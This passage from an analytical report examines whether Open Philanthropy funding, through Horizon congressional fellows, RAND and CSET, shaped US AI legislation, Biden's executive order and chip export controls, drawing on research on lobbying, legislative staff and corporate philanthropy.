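If the office uses the specialist as general help, the office still spends a tenth of its time on AI, so nine-tenths of the gift goes to other issues such as housing and farming. If the specialist takes over the AI work, AI gains 20 hours and the other issues together gain 20. In the last case, AI gets four times as much work as before and the other issues together lose 20 hours. The senator could hold the same opinions about AI in every row.

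Hall and Deardorff call the first kind of help a simple grant and compare the last case to a matching grant, in which the recipient has to contribute something to benefit. They think matching is more realistic because a lobbyist can't introduce a bill or negotiate with other senators. If a lobbyist suggests a good amendment, the legislator may tell an aide to drop other work and develop it. Matching doesn't always take time from other issues, since that depends on how willing the legislator is to trade progress on one issue for progress on another.

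A Horizon fellow could fit any of the three cases. Senator Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Supervising a fellow takes some of those aides' time, as in the matching case. The Senate Commerce Committee had its fellow work largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and that use is closer to general help. The host office decides how to use its fellow, so a donor can't be sure how much extra AI work the fellow will produce.

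The theory also predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies, especially those with power over the agenda, such as committee leaders. An office that already spent half its time on AI would put 20 of the 40 extra hours into AI even if it treated the specialist as general help, compared with four hours in the example above. Several early fellows did work for senators who were leading on AI, but this isn't evidence of a donor's strategy, because Horizon doesn't assign fellows to offices and an ambitious fellow would want to work for those senators anyway.

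Hall and Deardorff argued that this kind of help creates a problem for democracy even when every legislator behaves well. "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised," they wrote, because legislators work harder for the interests that can afford to help them. This argument supplies a mechanism for the objection from unequal power. It also explains why senators can honestly say that a fellow never changed their position.

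The theory assumes that a legislator's priorities are settled, which fits AI less well because many members of Congress had barely thought about it in 2023. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion mainly when a legislator has weak preferences, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Few AI bills were near such a vote in 2023, but weak preferences were common. A fellow who briefs an undecided senator every week may shape the senator's views as well as adding staff time, so the theory probably understates what a fellow could do in that office.

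### What studies of congressional staff have found

If staff influence their bosses, two members of Congress who have employed the same aide should behave more alike than other members. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) tested this in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, using employment records from 1997 to 2010. They compared the voting records and success in moving bills forward of members who had employed the same senior aide, such as a chief of staff, or the same policy aide, adjusting for party, seniority and other differences.

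Members who shared a senior aide had slightly more similar legislative effectiveness scores, which are based on how many bills a member sponsors, how important the bills are and how far they get. If the average score of the members linked to a representative rose by one point, the representative's own score would rise by about 0.04 points. This effect is small, since scores averaged about one point, and it became too small to distinguish from zero when Montgomery and Nyhan included policy aides in the analysis.

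The pattern was reversed for voting. Sharing senior aides made no detectable difference, but when the analysis also included policy aides, linked members voted slightly more alike, with an estimate of about 0.03. The second result is more relevant to fellows, whose role is closer to a policy aide's than a chief of staff's.

Even these small effects may not come from staff influence, since aides may move between members who were already similar. Montgomery and Nyhan checked for this by looking at pairs of offices that a senior aide would later move between. The aide could not yet have brought any influence from one office to the other, so any similarity would have to come from selection. They found no clear similarity, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as their main result.

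The voting measure summarises hundreds of votes on every subject, and almost none of them concerned AI, so the study doesn't show that an AI fellow has almost no effect. A fellow could write most of an office's only AI bill without noticeably changing the senator's overall record. The study is better evidence against the stronger claim that a few well-placed aides can redirect a member's politics in general.

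Other research suggests that the number of staff and their experience matter. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a positive correlation between the combined experience of an office's staff and the member's legislative effectiveness. That experience is partly knowledge of how Congress works, which a fellow straight from a laboratory lacks. The correlation may also arise because effective members attract and keep experienced staff.

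A better test would change the number of staff in some offices but not in others. This rarely happens, because Congress usually cuts or raises staff budgets for a whole chamber at once. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes an exception. In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organisations, which had given groups of members shared staff, so the leaders of those groups abruptly lost help that other members had never had. The article concludes that such a loss can make a lawmaker less effective. If so, gaining a free specialist probably helps, though a senator gains much less from one fellow than a group leader lost with a whole organisation.

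A survey of senior congressional aides gives reason to doubt that an office without fellows would simply follow its voters, as critics of the fellowships sometimes imply. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016 what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, including a higher minimum wage and limits on carbon dioxide. They compared the guesses with estimates of opinion in each district or state, most of them based on a national survey of about 50,000 people.

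About 91% of the aides underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide. Their guesses were less accurate when their own opinions were far from their constituents', and when they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups. Yet more than 80% had said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave.

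The survey also used a list experiment to ask a question that aides might not answer honestly. Aides reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, and some saw a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of aides the sensitive statement fits, without revealing any individual's answer. By this method, about 45% of the aides had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution.

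Only 101 aides from 91 offices answered, a response rate of 9.6%, and AI was not among the five policies. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also stressed that they had not measured how staff affect policy. Still, their results make it plausible that an office that doesn't know what the public thinks could rely on a specialist's concerns instead. They also show that business groups already have some of this influence, so removing the fellows would not leave offices listening only to voters.

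### What corporate charity shows about donors

Corporate foundations offer more evidence about donors, because they file tax returns that list their grants. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was then fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees.

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases systematically by matching grants from the foundations of large American companies to the committees members of Congress sat on and the issues each company lobbied on. When a member joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation tended to give more to charities in the member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. They also found that a nonprofit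 was more than four times as likely to get a corporate grant if a politician sat on its board, even after allowing for its size, state and type of work.

The researchers estimated the political share of companies' charitable giving by comparing it with their campaign contributions, which they assumed were entirely political. A 1% increase in the number of a company's issues covered by a congress member's committees was associated with about 0.637% more in campaign contributions but only 0.040% more in charitable giving. If political motives affect both kinds of giving in the same way, the political share of the charitable giving is 0.040 divided by 0.637, or 6.3%. That would have been about $1.13 billion in 2014, which the researchers estimated was two and a half times the annual contributions of political action committees to candidates.

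The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If a committee seat makes campaign money twice as useful as it makes charity, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The study also could not measure what the companies got in return, so it shows that some donors use charity to seek influence but not that they obtain it.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a later study by largely the same researchers, came closer to measuring results. It examined the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. In one example, the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for poor families, received $150,000 from Bank of America in 2010. The next year both organisations objected to a proposed mortgage rule on similar grounds, warning that large down payments would shut people out of home ownership.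 The researchers did not accuse either organisation of deception.

They found three patterns:

- **Nonprofits commented on the same rules as their donors.** A given company and nonprofit rarely commented on the same rule, with a chance of about 0.175% a year. A donation in the same year or the year before raised it by 76%, to roughly 0.3%. In their strictest test, donations made the year after the comments had no such link.
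- **The comments became more alike.** When they compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair at other times, a recent donation went with a rise in similarity of about 6% of a standard deviation. This is small, and only weakly significant in statistical terms.
- **Agencies paid the companies more attention.** When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's comment, and more likely to cite the company.

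The third result is the most important evidence on whether money changes policy, because it concerns what the government wrote. But an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it, so similar wording doesn't prove that the company won.

Some of this carries over to AI policy, where a think tank that receives a grant may well comment more often on its donor's subject, as the corporate grantees did. The motives are less comparable, because Walmart and Bank of America wanted rules that affected their profits, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna had mainly philanthropic reasons to fund AI policy and promised to give away any return on Anthropic. The corporate studies also covered grants to organisations, not salaries for people working in a senator's office, where a fellow takes instructions from the senator rather than the donor.

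### Did the donor change minds or choose people who agreed?

A grantee's views may match the donor's because the money changed the grantee's position, or because the donor chose a grantee who already agreed. Bertrand and colleagues call the first "comments-for-sale" and the second "comments facilitation". They tried to tell them apart by tracking the same pairs of companies and nonprofits over time, since unchanging shared views can't explain why a pair's comments become more alike just after a donation. But they conceded that a company might time its donations for when a nonprofit happens to agree with it.

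Nancy Connell complained that her superiors at Johns Hopkins had pressed staff to stress catastrophe, though this is disputed. Her complaint was about persuasion, but most of what reporters have documented about Open Philanthropy looks more like selection. For example, it gave grants to researchers who already worried about advanced AI, and in 2022 it put out a call for fellowship candidates.

Selection is more innocent because nobody has to say anything they don't believe, but it can still change policy. Suppose ten researchers study AI, five of whom favour licensing, and a donor pays for assistants and travel for those five. They will publish more and meet more congressional staff than the other five, and Congress may get the impression that most experts favour licensing, even though no researcher has changed position.

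The harm depends partly on whether lawmakers know about the money. *Hall of Mirrors* explains that an official who doesn't know about a grant will treat a nonprofit's decision to speak up as independent support. The official would give it less weight after learning that a company had paid the nonprofit to speak.

### Does the side with more money win?

Research on lobbying as a whole is less encouraging for donors. Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Existing policy was hard to change, and both sides often had wealthy allies. In a 2020 study cited by Bertrand and colleagues, Lorenz found that bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 were more likely to get a committee's attention if the groups supporting them had diverse interests. The number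 of groups and the size of their campaign contributions made no difference.

These results count against the idea that a billionaire can simply buy a law, but they may not hold as well for AI, for two reasons. First, a new subject has fewer existing rules and fewer established groups to defend them, so early money may have more influence. Second, a diverse coalition helps a bill, and a single donor can make a coalition look more diverse than it is. If a university centre, a defence think tank and a safety group that all depend on the same foundation endorse a proposal, a committee may mistake them for three independent supporters.

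Studies that look only at who wins can also miss the influence that Hall and Deardorff describe. An extra 60 hours a week of work on AI may produce hearings, drafts and amendments for years before any law passes. A donor who wanted Congress to take the subject seriously would count that as success.

### How to judge a particular case

General research can show that influence is plausible, but not that a fellow or a grant changed a particular bill. That takes evidence about the case itself, and four questions help to sort it:

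1. Was a person paid by the donor present?
2. Did that person work on the measure?
3. Does its text match what the person or the donor's grantees had proposed?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

The presence of funded staff is the easiest thing to establish, because Horizon publishes its placements and think tanks list their staff, but it is the weakest evidence that funding changes policy. Senator Young had a Horizon fellow while he was helping to lead the Senate's work on AI, but his office said the fellow mostly worked on biotechnology.

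Showing that a person worked on a measure requires emails, drafts, calendars or an account from someone who was there. Offices rarely provide these, and a refusal to answer, like the one from Senator Blumenthal's office, should count as missing evidence rather than confirmation that the person was involved.

A match between a grantee's paper and a bill is more persuasive when it is specific. Many people independently proposed that AI companies should test their models, so a bill that requires testing could have come from any of them. An unusual threshold or definition that appears first in a grantee's paper and then in a bill is much better evidence. The order has to be checked against drafts of the bill, because a think tank can just as easily copy from a draft. A fellow who gets an office to spend more time on AI may leave no trace in the text, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out influence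 over the agenda.

The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what an office would have done without its fellow. The best substitute is to compare it with similar offices. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices must have wanted a fellow who went elsewhere. Comparing their AI bills, hearings and amendments with those of the offices that got the fellows, before and after the placements, would separate the effect of a fellow from the interest in AI that made an office want one. Horizon and the offices presumably have the records for such a study, but none appears to have been published. For now, anyone judging a single bill has to ask who else wanted it, whether its sponsor had worked on the subject before the fellow arrived, and whether offices without fellows were writing similar bills at the same time.

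## Did the money shape the Biden administration's AI rules?

Critics cite two main examples of donors' money reaching federal policy. Researchers at the RAND Corporation helped to draft the executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and a former CSET researcher helped to design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Open Philanthropy had given large grants to both think tanks. No one has shown that its money changed what RAND's staff proposed for the order. Its link to the chip limits is weaker still, because the former CSET researcher was by then a government official paid by taxpayers.

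### How RAND became involved

Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott both worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House before moving to RAND, where Matheny became chief executive in 2022. On 8 March 2023, he warned a Senate committee that AI was advancing faster than policy and that companies were developing it largely outside the government's national security frameworks (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

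Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND, $5.5 million, in April. Matheny used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). On 19 April, Alstott emailed the licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy later made a biosecurity gift, which Politico put at $10 million and Open Philanthropy lists at $14 million.

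Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. In October, the month of the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million. Matheny divided it among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Luke Muehlhauser, who then sat on Anthropic's board, recommended the gift. Nothing links the gift to the order, and a gift this size probably took months to arrange, although the timing looks suspicious.

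Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported this in mid-December, and also that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from Ted Cruz that recounts these findings.

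RAND described its part more modestly. In 2023 a spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Two years later, a spokesperson said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. These accounts can all be true, since a recommendation can include draft text and a chief executive can leave the drafting to others. RAND could settle how much it wrote by publishing what it sent.

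RAND staff therefore worked on the measure itself, which is more than Politico established about any congressional fellow. But it is not clear that the donor paid for this work. The descriptions of the two AI gifts mention training and research, not help for the White House, and the public record doesn't show who paid Alstott's salary. RAND also had other money. Its annual revenue was more than $350 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, while the three gifts total $30 million at most. The gifts could still have paid for a large share of RAND's work on AI.

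### What section 4 required

In section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful AI models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Companies had to tell the government about:

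- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous

Until Commerce set a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

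Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data centre, with fast links between machines, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum.

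These rules required companies to report to the government. Section 4 left out licensing, the proposal that had most worried Deborah Raji and other critics, so a company that reported alarming test results did not need the government's permission to release the model.

### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). A comparison with section 4 supports only part of the claim.

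| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Owners had to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. Commerce was to propose rules on identifying foreign cloud customers and reporting their training runs | Partial |
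| Developers should protect their most powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations had to report their protections but did not have to meet a standard | Partial, with the same threshold |
| Independent assessors should review models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers had to report red-team results. No one could hold a model back | Weak |
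| Companies and agencies should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour | None |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines should check their customers' identities | The White House science office was to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen customers | Partial |
| Suppliers should screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework was to cover dangerous sequences but did not set a minimum length | Partial |

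Biden's order covered most of Alstott's subjects but was usually less strict. The closest of Alstott's six recommendations to licensing was an independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Biden asked companies only to report their own results. Alstott also wanted to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen, whereas the order encouraged them to do so and told agencies to make federally funded researchers buy from those that did.

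The cluster threshold was also looser than the one Alstott suggested. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At that speed, a cluster would need about 100,000 of them before its owner had to report it, ten times Alstott's figure of 10,000. At the chip's fastest advertised speed, the number falls to about 25,000, still well above his figure.

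The White House may have used weaker wording because officials thought the law allowed nothing stronger, rather than because they rejected RAND's advice. Alstott was addressing Congress, which can create new legal duties, while a president has to work with powers that Congress has already granted, such as the Defense Production Act or conditions on research grants.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the best textual evidence of RAND's influence, because it is much more specific than a general call for testing. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had presumably been working on it for months. Only dated drafts could show whether RAND suggested the number to the White House, Alstott repeated one that officials had already chosen, or both RAND and the White House took it from someone else.

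Cruz concluded from the overlap that the order was a plan to control speech, and he cited RAND's federal contracts on misinformation from 2021 and 2022 as support. But none of Alstott's six recommendations concerned speech. His testimony has no counterpart to the part of section 4 closest to Cruz's worry, on labelling AI-generated content. Cruz also wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". The order's general threshold was several times higher than the computing power used for any earlier system, as Alstott noted, so it exempted nearly every company.

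His requests to RAND were better than his argument, because the answers could have shown whether donors' money supported the drafting. He asked who had worked on the order or advised officials about it, and which RAND staff had been paid by another organisation since January 2021. He asked for answers by 27 September 2024, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

### Would the order have looked the same anyway?

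Several of the ideas in section 4 of Biden's order had other sources. The plan to identify foreign customers of cloud companies built on an order Donald Trump issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The gene synthesis framework was to incorporate existing government guidance. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models, protect the models' weights and share information about risks. Those promises overlap with three of Alstott's recommendations, including the two that Biden's order followed least.

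Some of the other sources were not independent of the donor. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists three witnesses on the day Alstott testified. Two of them, Alstott and Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, came from think tanks with large Open Philanthropy grants. Alstott's written testimony does not name the foundation, so the senators would not have learned about the grants from it. RAND discloses who pays for its published research, but a footnote in the testimony explains that it is not a research publication.

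Biden would almost certainly have issued an AI order without RAND. The order's eight principles included support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and the White House named the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* among the work it was building on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written that blueprint, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw attention away from present harms. The order is some evidence against his fear, at least for the White House, but he had been talking about Congress, where time is scarcer.

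RAND more plausibly affected the details of section 4, such as its thresholds and its attention to biological weapons. Even there, the donor's contribution was probably smaller than RAND's, because Matheny and Alstott had their views and White House contacts before the gifts. In a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, Matheny, then a US intelligence research official, urged his audience to seek government jobs. He said that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence", and recommended working at contractors and think tanks as another route. Fox News quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who accused Matheny of carrying out this plan ever since. RAND replied that he values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

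In the speech, six years before the first AI gift, Matheny said openly that he wanted people who shared his concerns to have influence in government. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his earlier work when it gave RAND the money. The donor seems to have chosen someone who already agreed with it, rather than paying him to change his mind. The gifts may still have let him hire more people and produce more work on the subjects he cared about. If so, the White House received something close to a legislative subsidy, in the form of free drafting for officials who already wanted to act.

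### Objections inside RAND and in Congress

Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, reported that Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruists' ideas. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* also reported accusations inside RAND that it was pushing the movement's agenda.

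In the interview with Schreckinger, Bordelon agreed that it was not unusual for a think tank to be close to the White House. He was more worried about the ideology and the amount of money behind it. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its grants beyond naming a subject, but its money was hard to refuse. He said this discouraged critics from speaking on the record and could create an "echo chamber" in which think tanks all stressed existential risk. He also said even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger.

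The staff's complaint deserves some weight because employees can see which projects get money. RAND denies that anyone changed a finding to please the donor, and the complaint doesn't show that anyone did. The published accounts also do not identify any AI project that RAND dropped because no donor would pay for it.

The House Science Committee raised a related concern in December 2023 about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Biden's order had put in charge of guidelines for testing AI. In a letter, the committee questioned how NIST was doing that job and how research from groups like RAND might affect it, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). The committee had a Horizon fellow working on AI that autumn. The letter suggests that taking a fellow did not stop the committee from scrutinising another part of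 the donor's network, although it doesn't show what the fellow did or advised.

### What remained after Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its instruction to collect reports from AI developers. Some of the testing work continued at the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST and the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the centre announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release, according to Fortune (2026).

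By then the administration was considering its own executive order on how to examine advanced models before release. Fortune attributed the change mainly to alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software security flaws. So an administration hostile to effective altruism considered a policy much like one Alstott had recommended, for reasons that did not depend on Open Philanthropy's grants. This makes it more plausible that a government would have taken up testing without RAND's help, though perhaps later than 2023.

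Opponents of the new order had more direct access than RAND's researchers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, were key in persuading Trump not to sign it. Trump issued a milder order on AI and cybersecurity in June. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the June order mostly extended existing industry practice to more federal agencies and did little to change how companies behave.

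That month The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited the report, defended the centre's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies, and praised their public research on the security flaws of Chinese models. By 2026, at least one Republican senator was defending the testing programme as a way to compete with China. That argument has little to do with the beliefs of the donors who supported such testing in 2023.

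### CSET and the limits on chip exports

The case that the money shaped the chip export rules rests mainly on Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity before Matheny recruited him to the White House. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the broader rule that May. An April 2026 Washington Examiner article on Buchanan's posting called it simply "the rule restricting chip exports", which could give readers the false impression that all the controls had ended.

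Buchanan worked on the policy in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed Georgetown University for his salary, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his time in office. Horizon, by contrast, pays its own fellows. The newspaper noted that universities and think tanks typically keep paying the staff they lend, so someone who saw only Georgetown's payroll records could easily have concluded that the donor was covering the cost.

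Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET could have helped indirectly, by creating a think tank where Buchanan could develop his ideas and Matheny could get to know him. That probably made it easier for the White House to find him, but he was also a Georgetown professor with expertise in a field where the government was short of people. The administration wanted more recruits like him. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, a White House task force recommended in April 2024 that outside institutions be asked to expand their use and funding of exchange programmes such as IPA assignments.

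There is less textual evidence here than there is for RAND. CSET researchers had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment since 2019, so their proposals could be compared with the October 2022 restrictions, but the Washington Examiner did not do this. It relied on Buchanan's career and Anthropic's support for the controls, neither of which shows where a provision came from. Matheny had also left the White House in June 2022, four months before the first set of controls and more than two years before the second.

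The United States had strong reasons to restrict these chips, whoever funded CSET. Advanced chips can help an army design weapons, break into computer systems and analyse surveillance data, and American officials feared that China's armed forces would use them for all three. Officials had begun acting on that fear before CSET could have had much effect. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much American chip technology in 2019 and 2020, and pressed the Dutch government to stop the chip-equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Opponents argue that controls reduce American companies' sales and push China to make its own chips. Those are serious objections to the policy, but the source of CSET's money doesn't help to settle whether they are right.

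Buchanan told the newspaper that he had spent his whole career working to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He added that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring academics like him into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. His account of the act weakens any suggestion that the posting itself was improper or partisan. His years at a donor-funded think tank could still have influenced his advice, but the same could be said of almost any expert a government recruits from outside.

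When the Trump administration dropped the January 2025 rule, it left the October 2022 controls in place. But in December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip the controls had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers. By then, supporters of tighter limits were also pursuing them in Congress through a bill called the GAIN AI Act.

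## Did the fellows shape bills and priorities in Congress?

Reporters have linked Horizon fellows to two prominent AI proposals in Congress: the licensing framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced in 2023, and the GAIN AI Act, a chip bill that Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025. Blumenthal and Banks each hosted a fellow, but no one has shown that either fellow worked on their senator's proposal, and Congress enacted neither proposal. There is better evidence that fellows helped with routine work on AI and export controls. The claim that they pushed other AI problems off the agenda has little support, though no one has tested it properly.

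### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On 8 September 2023 they announced an outline for an AI bill. It would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" to register with an independent body that could issue licences and audit applicants, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

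Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow that autumn who had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy listed the 15 members of the first cohort in 2022, and none went to Blumenthal, so the fellow probably started in 2023, perhaps not long before the announcement. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but insisted that the senator put consumers ahead of industry.

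The framework resembles earlier proposals from researchers at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy. Jeff Alstott of RAND had circulated his licensing plan among congressional staff by April. In June Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. CSET later cited his testimony in a commentary on the framework and hoped its research would continue to inform such proposals. But CSET did not report that the senators' staff had used its work. Licensing was also not a distinctive idea by then, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended it to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May.

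The best evidence of where the framework came from is an outline Hawley was already circulating three months earlier, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described on 7 June. Politico did not report a Horizon fellow in his office.

| Subject | Hawley's outline, June 2023 | Joint framework, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Required to create generative AI models | Required for advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses, under an independent body with audit powers |
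| Liability | People could sue companies over harm from AI models | Companies liable for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms |
| Personal data | Stiff fines for collecting sensitive data without consent | Covered through liability for privacy breaches |
| China and other rivals | No imports of Chinese AI technology, and no American help for China's AI | Export controls and sanctions on transfers of advanced models |
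| Children | Limits on offering or advertising AI to them | Strict limits on generative AI involving them |
| Disclosure | Not among the five principles | Developers disclose training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and providers label deepfakes |

Most of the framework, including licensing, was therefore on Hawley's list by June. The main additions were the independent body and the disclosure rules. A fellow could have helped draft those, but so could many other people. Blumenthal said that his conversations with industry leaders such as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had encouraged him (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The subcommittee had also heard from Altman and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*,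 2023). The AI companies did not need a fellow to make their case to the sponsors, because they could do so in person.

Blumenthal hoped to have a bill by the end of 2023, but the licensing plan does not appear to have become one. Two years later the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. MacKenzie writes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would have to submit their systems before deployment for tests of whether people could turn them into weapons or lose control of them. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

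The 2025 bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in both Alstott's Senate testimony and Biden's executive order. In September 2023, that match would have been good evidence of a bill's origin, but it was much weaker evidence by 2025, because California's SB 53 used the same threshold and the senators could have copied it from several places. A fellow who arrived in 2023 would also normally have finished by then.

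The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Legisletter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, shows one cosponsor among the committee's 28 members and no action after the referral.

### The GAIN AI Act

Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, which the Senate passed 77 to 20 in October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

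The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether its Horizon fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no response. The newspaper established that the fellow was there earlier, when the office wrote joint letters with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's relationship with China and gaps in the export rules. It did not say whether the fellow was still there when Banks's office drafted the bill.

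The letters make some involvement plausible, since an office working on chip exports would naturally ask its technology specialist for help. They also suggest that the bill had other causes. Warren and Banks disagree about most things, yet both worried about Nvidia's sales to China. A nationalist senator could easily like the idea of putting American buyers first, whether or not he fears an AI catastrophe. No one has published a comparison of the bill's text with proposals from Open Philanthropy's grantees, which might show whether any of it came from them.

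Supporters of export controls include national security hawks and effective altruists, so the bill's aims alone can't show which group influenced Banks. Some people in the AI industry doubted that American buyers needed the help. Altman, for one, had argued that a lack of advanced chips was not holding American companies back.

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia had campaigned against it, and Trump was by then loosening the limits on chip sales to China. If the fellow did help Banks get the measure through the Senate, that help was not enough to overcome their opposition.

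### What fellows are known to have worked on

Horizon's profiles of its fellows are more direct evidence than the reporting on either bill. The Washington Examiner found two profiles that mention export controls. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

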